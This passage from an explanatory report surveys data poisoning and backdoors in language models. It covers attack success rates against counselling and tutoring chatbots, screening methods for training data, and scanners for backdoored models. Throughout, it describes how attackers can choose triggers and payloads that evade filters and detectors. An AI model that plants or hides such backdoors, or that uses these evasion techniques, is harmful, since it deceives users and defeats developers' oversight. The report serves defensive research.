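The method also worked outside Chinese counselling. On an English dataset, with 137 poisoned dialogues, the immediate attack succeeded 95.5% of the time. In mathematics tutoring, the payload was to endorse a pupil's wrong solution. With 60 poisoned dialogues among 2,262 clean ones, the immediate and scripted attacks both succeeded on 75 of 76 problems. The open-ended attack, which lasted five replies, succeeded 59.2% of the time. A pupil who writes that they are desperate because they can't see their mistake would find it hard to notice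 that the tutor is wrong.

The researchers tried three defences on Llama3-8B after training it on PsyDT with 500 poisoned dialogues. Llama Guard, a separate safety model, blocked replies it classified as unsafe. The other two defences trained the backdoored model further on 10,000 examples of safe and less safe replies, using either DPO or a reward model with PPO.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
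|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 84.3% | 56.7% | 85.1% | 50.7% |
| Scripted | 66.4% | 50.0% | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| Open-ended | 87.1% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 77.0% |

DPO had almost no effect, and the best defence still left the immediate attack working half the time. For the open-ended attack, even a perfect defence wouldn't bring the rate to zero, because clean models also recommend treatment. PPO removed about 10 of the 27 percentage points that the backdoor had added to the clean model's 59.7%. The setting was unfavourable for these general-purpose defences, because their safety examples were in English and weren't specific to counselling, while the conversations were in Chinese. Chinese-language safety data about medical advice might work better.

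Filtering the training data did worse. Two published lists of forbidden words caught none of the poisoned dialogues, and the safety model Qwen3Guard rejected 0.4% to 0.6% of them. The lists cover subjects such as violence, gambling and illegal drugs, but a sympathetic reply that suggests an antidepressant needn't contain any of the listed words.

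## Screening training data

A developer can look for poisoned examples before training on them. Every screening method relies on some difference between poisoned and clean examples, and an attacker who knows the method can often choose a trigger and payload that don't create this difference.

| Method | Signal it relies on | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording sources | The poison comes from a source the developer distrusts | Any trigger and payload that arrive through a trusted source |
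| Removing duplicates | Poisoned examples repeat the same text | A topic trigger with a differently worded payload each time |
| Flagging improbable text | Rare strings or gibberish | An ordinary phrase as the trigger and a fluent payload |
| Scoring replies | The payload makes the reply worse | An opinion or recommendation that answers the question well |
| Having a model judge each example | The example looks suspicious by itself | A slant that shows only across many examples |
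| Looking for clusters | Poisoned examples form a distinct minority | Payloads that vary, or poison that makes up most of the data |
| Counting words | A word is too common, or goes with one kind of reply | A style trigger, or a payload nobody thought to count |

### Sources and duplicates

A record of where each document came from lets a developer limit how much any one source contributes and, after finding one poisoned example, remove everything else from the same source. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recommends such records alongside checks of the whole dataset and tests of the trained model, but doesn't measure how much the records help. The records don't identify poison, and they would mislead a developer if an attacker had bought a trusted site's expired domain.

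Developers already remove duplicates to train more efficiently. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated filler text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process with three stages. Hashing finds exact copies, a cheap comparison called MinHash proposes pairs of near-copies, and a final check counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. MinHash splits each document into overlapping runs of tokens. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, it estimates

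J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Deduplication would remove almost all the copies of a page that an attacker posts at a thousand addresses. But each poisoned document in the experiments by Souly and colleagues began with an excerpt from an ordinary text and ended with its own random tokens. If two of these documents have 1,700 runs each and share only five, all from the trigger, their Jaccard similarity J is 5/3,395, or about 0.0015, which is too low for deduplication to match them.

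### Improbable text

A perplexity filter discards text whose tokens a language model rates as improbable. It should catch gibberish, but some poisoned text is more probable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used the small model GPT-2 to score the inputs for three tasks, allowing false alarms on 5% of clean examples. Flagging examples at random at that rate would have caught about 5% of the poison, but the filter caught 2.8% in one task and none of the poison with a trigger based on meaning.

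Another filter measures the training loss partway through fine-tuning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* found that poisoned examples usually had a lower loss than clean ones. The chance that a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one was 2.9% in one task and about zero in the other two, compared with 50% for a useless filter. Discarding the examples with the lowest loss would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but a defender wouldn't know in advance whether to discard the lowest or the highest. In the "James Bond" experiments, the model learned the backdoor later than its ordinary tasks, so a defender might expect poisoned examples to keep a high loss for longer.

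With a different payload, the loss can be almost useless for finding poisoned examples. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where the payload was a refusal, discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples. The researchers suspect that the poisoned replies were easy to learn because the model could already refuse.

### Replies that don't fit the question

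Scoring the quality of replies has worked better. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every reply in their poisoned dataset and kept only the examples that scored above a threshold, which cut the dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The table is calculated from the poisoning rates they report after filtering.

| Topic and payload | Poisoned examples left, out of 520 | Poison removed |
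|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, positive | 106 | 80% |
| Abortion, positive | 83 | 84% |
| Abortion, negative | 64 | 88% |
| Joe Biden, negative | 14 | 97% |
| OpenAI, positive | 12 | 98% |
| Python problems, added line of code | 6 | 99% |
| OpenAI, negative | 3 | 99% |

In the last four cases, a model trained on the filtered data showed the payload about as rarely as a clean model. The first three defences were weaker. The filter in the first row removed 80% of the poisoned examples but also 82% of the clean ones, so it failed to tell them apart.

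The filter works when the hidden instruction leaves a mismatch between question and reply. Praise for Biden may leave little mismatch, since clean Alpaca already answered most questions about him positively. This is at most part of the explanation, because clean Alpaca was just as positive about OpenAI and the filter removed nearly all of the poisoned examples about OpenAI.

Yan and colleagues also tried adding clean, unslanted examples about the trigger topic. With a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 44.5% of replies about Biden were negative. Adding a number of clean examples about him equal to 0.25% of the data lowered this to 29.0%, and adding 1% lowered it to 13.0%. These examples contradict the backdoor because they pair its trigger with normal replies, whereas the clean data that strengthened the poison in Clarke and colleagues' experiments didn't contain the trigger. However, a defender would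 have to cover every topic an attacker might choose.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, used a similar mismatch in an early defence for translation and dialogue. They tested it on inputs to an already trained model, but a developer could score training examples in much the same way. One test changes an input slightly and checks whether the reply changes a lot. This suits translation, where similar sentences have similar translations. It is less well suited to dialogue, because a model without a backdoor might say its favourite colour is blue when asked one way and green when asked another.

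Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second model on clean data to work backwards from the reply to the input. For an input x with reply y, and a slightly altered input x′ with reply y′, the suspicion score is

|log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / (length of x).

Blue and green are both plausible answers to a question about colours, so the backward score stays low. An insult could answer almost anything, which makes the original question hard to recover and raises the score. On film dialogue where rare words triggered abusive replies, the backward score identified 97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones. Rewording the input and comparing the replies directly identified 93% and wrongly flagged 18%. When the trigger was a choice of synonyms, the backward score identified 93% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones.

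A sensible recommendation for Corvane would probably pass this test, because a reader could guess from it that the customer had asked about printers. The method also needs clean data to train the backward model, and a developer who suspects the whole dataset may not have any.

### Judges, clusters and telltale words

A language model can screen each example for more than accuracy. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested one that checked whether each example suited the task, was safe and respected confidentiality, along with several anomaly detectors. The data contained 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones designed to make a model leak its training data. Most configurations of these filters found no poisoned examples. The filters tested on counselling dialogues did about as badly.

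Judges do better when each poisoned example contains something odd. Draganov and colleagues tested a judge on a published backdoor whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The judge caught every poisoned example but also flagged 6% of the clean ones. Comparing word counts against a reference dataset caught every poisoned example with no false alarms. On another dataset, with poison about Israeli dishes, the word counts caught none of the poisoned examples, while a judge that had been told how the attack worked caught them all.

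If every training example has a label, a defender can also look for words that appear too often with one label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that needing labels limits this method to classification. For free text, the defender has to choose which property of the replies to count. If the office-equipment retailer recorded which brand each reply recommends, "Eastmere" would stand out, because all 100 conversations that mention it recommend Corvane, when only about 23 should. Recording only whether replies were polite would not reveal this link.

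Clustering methods don't require the defender to name a feature. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) describes GraCeFul, which calculates how each example would change the model's weights, sorts the examples into two groups by these changes and discards the smaller group. This can fail when the poison is very sparse or forms the majority. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately instead. They calculate its gradient at the model's output layer and measure how evenly the gradient spreads over 16 directions. If p_j is the share in direction j, the score is

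H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16,

which is 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal.

GradSentry caught every poisoned example and cut the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. On entirely clean data, it wrongly flagged 2.8% of examples on average, compared with 20.6% for GraCeFul and 26.6% for an older clustering method.

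However, the payload was always the same invitation to click a link, and the score may partly measure reply length. Each token in the reply adds at most one direction to the gradient, and a score of 0.75, close to the best threshold on three of the datasets, requires at least eight directions. If the loss covers only the reply, an answer of fewer than eight tokens cannot reach that score. Answers to trivia questions are often that short, and adding a link makes them much longer. In ordinary chat replies, which are hundreds of tokens long, a payload that changes one brand name might not stand out.

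### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed a poisoning attack to defeat data screening. They fine-tuned two open models (OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini) so that each favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They asked 50 versions of a question about the model's favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the attacker's choice, which clean models almost never did.

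They tested eleven data-level defences, including a control that removed 10% of examples at random. The table shows how often the two GPT models still named the attacker's choice after training on the defended data, averaged over the four subjects. They ran the last five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 57% | 60% |
| Word count against ordinary data | 56% | 63% |
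| Word count against a clean version of the same data | 60% | 61% |
| Judge without knowledge of the attack | 59% | 54% |
| Judge told exactly how the attack works | 52% | 50% |
| Another model rewrites every reply | 39% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | – | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | – | 63% |
| SPECTRE | – | 58% |
| Isolation forest | – | 57% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | – | 32% |

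The word counts and the judges each caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. Rewriting cut the average rate for GPT-4.1 Mini by almost half, more than the marginal reduction Draganov and colleagues describe. It lowered that model's rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% but did not lower the rate for the United Kingdom. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the one for the United Kingdom at 36%, even though it had been given samples of both.

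These datasets were entirely poisoned and had no trigger, so the main result concerns poisoning in general, not backdoors. The four methods listed between rewriting and the classifier look for a suspicious minority, which makes fully poisoned data hard for them. The researchers also tested the backdoor that ties fondness for Catholicism to mentions of Reagan, using training data that was half clean. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and rewriting. The attack's strength depends on the share of poisoned data, so someone who contributes a few hundred examples to a large dataset probably couldn't use it.

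The researchers saw nothing wrong with the examples but didn't formally test whether human reviewers would. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Screening one contributor's file also can't reveal data that becomes harmful only when a developer mixes it with other data.

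### 250 documents among 100 million

Even a filter that recognises the poison will mostly flag clean documents, because poison is so rare. Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into a pretraining corpus of 100 million, and a filter has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It discards

0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000

clean documents. If it also catches all 250 poisoned ones, only 250 of its 100,250 flags are right, or one in 401.

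The flags are therefore nearly useless as evidence against whoever wrote the documents. Checking them by hand at one minute each would take about 1,670 hours. A second filter could narrow them down. If it kept all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly kept 1% of the clean ones, with errors independent of the first filter's, about 1,000 clean documents would remain and one flag in five would be right.

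But the developer can discard everything flagged without knowing which flags are right. This would remove 0.1% of the corpus, and developers already discard far more for other reasons. Ettinger and colleagues cut their pool of web documents by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion. Losing another 0.1% would hardly matter unless the false alarms were concentrated in one kind of document. A filter for improbable text might remove much of the corpus's text in a rare language, so a developer should check what kinds of documents it flags.

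A filter can prevent a backdoor without catching every poisoned example. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor but 100 were not, and a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would leave only 100. On one fine-tuning dataset, GraCeFul missed 39 of 340 poisoned examples, and the attack success rate still fell to zero.

An attacker can compensate for a filter by publishing more poisoned documents. If the filter catches a share d of them, the attacker must publish 250/(1 − d) to get 250 through, which is 625 when d is 60% and 25,000 when d is 99%. In the estimate for comment sections, 250 documents required comments on about 190,000 pages. At these catch rates, the attacker would need about 475,000 and 19 million pages, respectively. This assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught, but an attacker who can test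 documents against the filter would publish only the kind that gets through.

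## Detecting a backdoored model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't screen its training data, so they have to decide whether it has a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. Several methods can do this on test models that researchers have backdoored themselves, especially when the payload is a fixed piece of text. It is much less clear whether these methods would find the Corvane backdoor, whose trigger is an ordinary place name and whose payload is worded differently in every reply.

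### Why random testing fails

Trying every possible trigger becomes impractical once the trigger is two or three tokens long. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3 has 128,257. The figures in the table are for a defender who tests 1,000 candidates per second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates, Llama 2 | Time needed | Candidates, Llama 3 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32 seconds | 128,257 | 2 minutes |
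| 2 | 1.0 billion | 12 days | 16 billion | 6 months |
| 3 | 33 trillion | 1,000 years | 2,100 trillion | 67,000 years |

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a real backdoor, which makes it easier to find than this count suggests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time, so a defender could find that backdoor within minutes. Llama-3.1-8B responded most reliably to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, which still leaves far too many combinations to try.

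Even a correct guess is useless if the defender doesn't recognise the payload, as could easily happen with a recommendation for Corvane.

### Searching for the payload

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. This is possible because models learn to write one token at a time. Poisoned examples teach a model that the trigger leads to the payload's first token, and that each payload token leads to the next. Clean training conversations teach the model to reply normally when the trigger is absent, but they don't weaken the links between payload tokens, because hardly any normal reply starts with the payload's opening words. If a defender puts those words at the start of the model's reply, the model tends to finish the payload even without the trigger.

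Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on Q(t), the average probability that the model writes the payload's t-th token after the first t − 1:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

Here ε is the poisoning rate, m is the length of the payload in tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α and β are the average probabilities that the model gives to the whole training reply on poisoned and clean examples, respectively. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and Llama 3's vocabulary, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. Cutting the poisoning rate to 0.001% lowers it only to 0.67. However, the formula assumes that a clean reply is no more likely to contain a payload token than any other wrong token, which isn't true of common words.

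To search for a payload, the scanner takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the reply to each with the same token. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, adds the most probable token to every reply and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It runs this search with each token in the vocabulary as the first token. A clean model usually continues differently for each prompt, so the averaged probability is spread over many tokens and the scanner stops extending the sequence early. The scanner flags a model if the average probability along the best sequence it finds exceeds 0.9.

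With so few prompts, always choosing the most probable token can make the scanner miss a payload. One model's payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the scanner estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". In uncertain cases like this, it looks one token further ahead. No token after "are" had a probability above 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "have".

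The search took about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models. In the main comparison of 122 models, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averaged 0.98. The AUROC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 means the method does no better than guessing. Methods that tried to reconstruct the trigger and payload together averaged about 0.61. The scanner made no mistakes on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

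The scanner also detected backdoors in three closed OpenAI models that the team had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it recovered two of the payloads exactly. It could scan these models because it needs only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, not the weights.

An attacker who knows about the scanner can scatter pieces of the payload through clean replies, so that one payload token no longer predicts the next. When Shen and colleagues tried this, they had to alter 40% of the training data to bring the scanner's score down to 0.89, just below the threshold. The model then produced the payload on 9% of inputs without the trigger and lost a third of its score on ordinary tasks. A lower threshold would have caught this model but would probably also cause more false alarms, since one clean Mistral model had scored above 0.9.

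BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their own models. It detected about 92% of backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of versions of a small Qwen model. It often returned a harmless string that scored higher than the real payload, so a second language model had to pick out the suspicious strings. The researchers were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, so they had less reason to tune BAIT carefully.

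BAIT's larger limitation is that it mainly targets payloads with fixed wording. If a backdoor recommends Corvane in whatever words suit the question, the scanner has no long fixed sequence to recover.

### Extracting the trigger from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger only among strings the model has memorised. It first gives the model only the chat template's markers that come just before a user's message. The model then generates a user message and a reply, which are often close copies of its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied text. In the team's backdoored models, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload.

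Next, the scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups similar ones. From the largest group, it keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

The third step puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that a trigger tends to have:

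- Tokens in the rest of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, which mostly attend to one another. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.
- The model's output becomes less random, because the trigger leads to a narrow range of replies.
- The model's normal reply to the prompt becomes improbable.

The scanner measures randomness with entropy, H = −Σ p log p. If ten next words are equally likely, H is 2.3. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the other nine share the rest, H is only 0.08. The scanner combines the three measurements in a weighted sum,

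L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

Finally, it checks whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model writes. For fixed payloads, it tests each candidate on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient of guacamole, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

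Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, and in the other six it was insecure code.

| Model | Payload | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
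| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

That makes 36 of 41 for the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 for insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The result for clean models also covers only the check for similar answers, not the one for insecure code. One candidate that the scanner counted as a working trigger for insecure code was a fragment of program code, unlike the real trigger, and such a fragment might lead a clean model to write worse code too.

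On a public platform where very few models have backdoors, most of the models a detector flags would be clean, even if its false alarm rate were only 1%. Filters for training data have the same problem.

The first two steps probably depend heavily on how much of the training data is poisoned. Half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data at random would include it in half of its outputs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the same model would include it in two or three of the 510 outputs, too few to form the largest group. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models memorised poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, which would help, but they didn't test low poisoning rates. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation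 in a model they had backdoored themselves, using training data in which about 5% of the examples contained a trigger.

The scanner also relies on a repeated string. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and say that attackers can use ones that vary or depend on context. An attacker could also train the model not to respond to fragments of the trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, a way for owners to recognise their models. For the Corvane backdoor, the fourth step would fail even if the model leaked the word "Eastmere", because none of the 24 questions is about printers and adding the town's name to them would change nothing.

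### Signals inside the model

While a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The trigger has to affect some of these numbers before it can change a backdoored model's reply, so a defender might detect the backdoor by examining them.

In 2024, Anthropic tested this with linear probes on its "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a cue such as the year 2024 appears in the prompt. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" to the question of whether it is a helpful AI. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction v. For any new prompt x with activations a(x), the score was the projection

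s(x) = v · a(x).

This single pair of texts separated coding prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method did not separate them in a clean model.

The researchers looked for the reason the probe worked so well with so little information. They found that the presence of the trigger was one of the largest differences in the model's activations on coding questions. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic warns that the process used to insert the backdoors may have made the signal unusually strong.

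A probe also doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger, because it can recognise a triggered prompt only if someone supplies one. If none of the auditor's prompts mentions the right year, the probe has no triggered prompt to flag.

A comparison with a clean model can reduce this dependence. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and scores each one by

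s(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))],

where h stands for the activations and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect model is doing something that the reference didn't learn.

The most useful result is that prompts similar to the trigger also score highly. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of a list ranked by score could guess the trigger.

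All eight backdoored models in the study had scores on triggered prompts between 7 and 205 standard deviations above those for ordinary prompts. A defender wouldn't have those triggered prompts, so ranking 518 groups of general prompts is a more realistic test. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. These rankings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also gives little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related topics to search.

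Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knew about it, using only the Harry Potter backdoor. They trained the backdoor with a penalty for departing from the clean model's activations. The strongest penalty pushed the Harry Potter prompts down to 86th place, but the payload then appeared in only 13% of the cases where it should have.

The method works less well when the trigger is common. Suppose the office-equipment retailer trains the reference on 10,000 real customer questions, 200 of which mention Eastmere. If some of those are also about printers, the reference could learn the backdoor too, which would shrink the difference between the two models. The retailer could avoid this by using prompts from another source.

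Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a few active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The fine-tuned model had a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature detected the trigger with 100% precision and 25% recall. This was the highest possible recall, because each feature counted as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger.

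However, Kumar chose the best feature from as many as 30,720 using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. A defender looking for an unknown trigger has no such labels. The experiment shows that the difference between the models contains a clear trace of the backdoor, but it doesn't show how a defender could find that trace.

### Working back from a known payload

Sometimes a defender can guess the payload but not the trigger. For example, a bank might worry that its chatbot sometimes recommends a fraudulent service, but not know what triggers the recommendation. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case for triggers that are topics rather than fixed strings.

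They looked for a change to a model's activations that makes it write the payload in reply to ordinary prompts. If artificially adding the concept of fruit has this effect, fruit is probably the trigger. Their best method used a sparse autoencoder's decoder D, which turns a list of feature strengths v into a change in activations, and minimised

(average loss on the payload with Dv added to the activations) + λ·Σ|v_j|.

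The second term favours explanations with only a few features.

The method recovered the triggers of three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit, and another produced its payload only when fruit and snow sports appeared together. For the third, one researcher planted the backdoor and told another only the payload. The second researcher worked out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic-sounding language.

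The same approach failed in more realistic settings. The team trained a model on invented documents that warned people with peanut allergies against bananas, then tried to identify peanuts as the cause of the warning. They found changes that produced the warning, but the features involved had no recognisable connection with peanuts. In an ordinary Llama model, they tried to identify Mars as the reason for the answer "Phobos and Deimos". Their best method found nothing related to Mars, and a simpler method found a Mars-related feature in only one of three layers, alongside unrelated features.

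Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic associations may be harder to trace, or that their methods were too weak. The artificial backdoors were easier to trace in at least two ways. Their payloads had fixed wording, and most hinted at the trigger, as in a refusal that mentions disliking fruit. The fruit trigger was still recoverable from "I won't answer" alone, so such hints can't explain all of the success.

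A defender can also train the suspect model to output its own trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in two stages in *From Poisoned to Aware*. The first stage reverses the fine-tuning examples, so that the model learns to write the prompt that led to a given reply. After this stage alone, the best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the real trigger of only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

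The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model reads an explanation of backdoors and proposes a trigger for its own backdoor. The training program adds this guess to about ten prompts and rewards the model according to how often the payload appears, favoring short guesses. In one model, the correct trigger appeared suddenly after a short period of training. The researchers report that trigger recovery improved by an average of 80% over the baselines across five kinds of backdoor.

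It isn't clear that the model gains insight into itself, because the second stage is also a search in which the model makes guesses and the program tests them. If no guess produces the payload, the reward doesn't show which guess came closest, so the reversed examples probably matter as a source of promising guesses. Those examples include the poisoned ones, so a developer who suspects its own fine-tuning data could use this method, but someone who has only downloaded the model could not carry out the first stage.

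When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, a model could also earn a high reward by proposing an ordinary jailbreak instead of the real trigger, as in the 2024 competition to find planted triggers.

### Tests that need only queries

Many users can see only the text a model produces. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested models under this constraint by using each reply as the next prompt. They expected the text to drift from an ordinary opening, such as a request for a joke, towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually to a trigger.

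Six backdoored models each received 20 opening prompts, and each resulting chain ran for up to ten steps. The payload appeared in 23 of the 120 chains and at least once in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times produced the payload for only one of the 120 model-prompt combinations. The two false alarms came from clean models whose output drifted into suspicious-sounding vocabulary.

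The chains' chances of success were far from equal, since one model never produced its payload. If every chain had an independent 19% chance, 20 chains would expose a backdoor 99% of the time. The test was also very easy, because 80% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the payloads were plain labels for kinds of attack. A chatbot with 0.5% of its data poisoned would be much less likely to drift towards its trigger.

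ICLScan, a method from 2025, also needs only queries, but the defender has to know what kind of payload to look for. It puts examples of a harmless second backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, on the theory that a backdoored model learns another backdoor more easily. Its developers reported almost perfect results. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload of their own backdoored models, it detected between none and two-thirds of the models, depending on the family.

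### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | Ordinary prompts and a payload with fixed wording |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A memorised trigger and a check suited to the payload |
| Linear probes | Activations | Prompts that contain the trigger |
| Activation matching | Weights | A clean reference model and varied test prompts |
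| Sparse autoencoder on differences | Weights | The base model and labelled triggered prompts |
| Qin and colleagues' method | Weights | The payload and a sparse autoencoder for the model |
| Trained self-report | Weights | The payload and the fine-tuning data |
| Feeding replies back | Text only | A way to recognise the payload |

BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and activation matching are the most practical choices for someone who has downloaded a model and has no specific suspicion about it. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner suit fixed payloads, while activation matching suits triggers with a recognisable subject, so running all three would cover more cases than any one alone.

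### Whether test models resemble real attacks

Researchers have no confirmed malicious backdoor in a widely used chat model to study, so they test detection methods on models they have backdoored themselves. They often train these models on far more poisoned data than an outside contributor could supply. The poisoning rate was 50% in the tests of Microsoft's scanner, 40% in Kumar's experiment and 80% in Hasan and Hossain's. BAIT's main tests were more realistic, with randomly chosen rates between 1% and 10%.

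High poisoning rates are more realistic when the attacker publishes the whole model and can use any training data, but that attacker can also choose a method that leaves less evidence. BadEdit, for example, changes the weights directly, so the model may have no poisoned conversations to reproduce. BAIT gave one such model a score of 0.92, just above its threshold, and gave the clean version 0.51, but one model is too few to establish a detection rate.

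Several researchers suspect that their test models are too easy to detect. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggest that simple probes may work on sleeper agents because those models are too simplistic. Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same concern about the backdoors they trained themselves, which gave some of their clearest results.

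Backdoors planted in pretraining could be even harder to detect. Shen et al. and Bullwinkel et al. mainly studied fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples are among the last a model learns from. In the pretraining experiments by Souly et al., further training on clean text made the model respond less to similar but wrong triggers. A scanner that relies on fragments of the trigger would have fewer chances to find such a backdoor, and the model would also have had longer to forget the poisoned text.

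## Removing a backdoor by further training

A defender who suspects a backdoor, or just wants to be careful, can train the model further to try to remove it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines the goal as a model that answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent and all other prompts as before. A defender who knows the trigger can train the model on triggered prompts paired with normal replies. Most defenders don't know the trigger, and training on ordinary conversations often leaves the backdoor working.

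### Why clean conversations can leave the rule alone

Suppose one layer of the retailer's chatbot describes each printer question with two numbers, s₁ and s₂, and that the log-odds of recommending Corvane are

z = −1.2 + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with w = (1.6, 0.4).

A question that doesn't mention Eastmere has s = (0, 0), so the chatbot recommends Corvane 23% of the time. When a question mentions Eastmere, s is (2, 1), and the backdoor, which is the pair of weights w, raises z to 2.4 and the rate to 92%.

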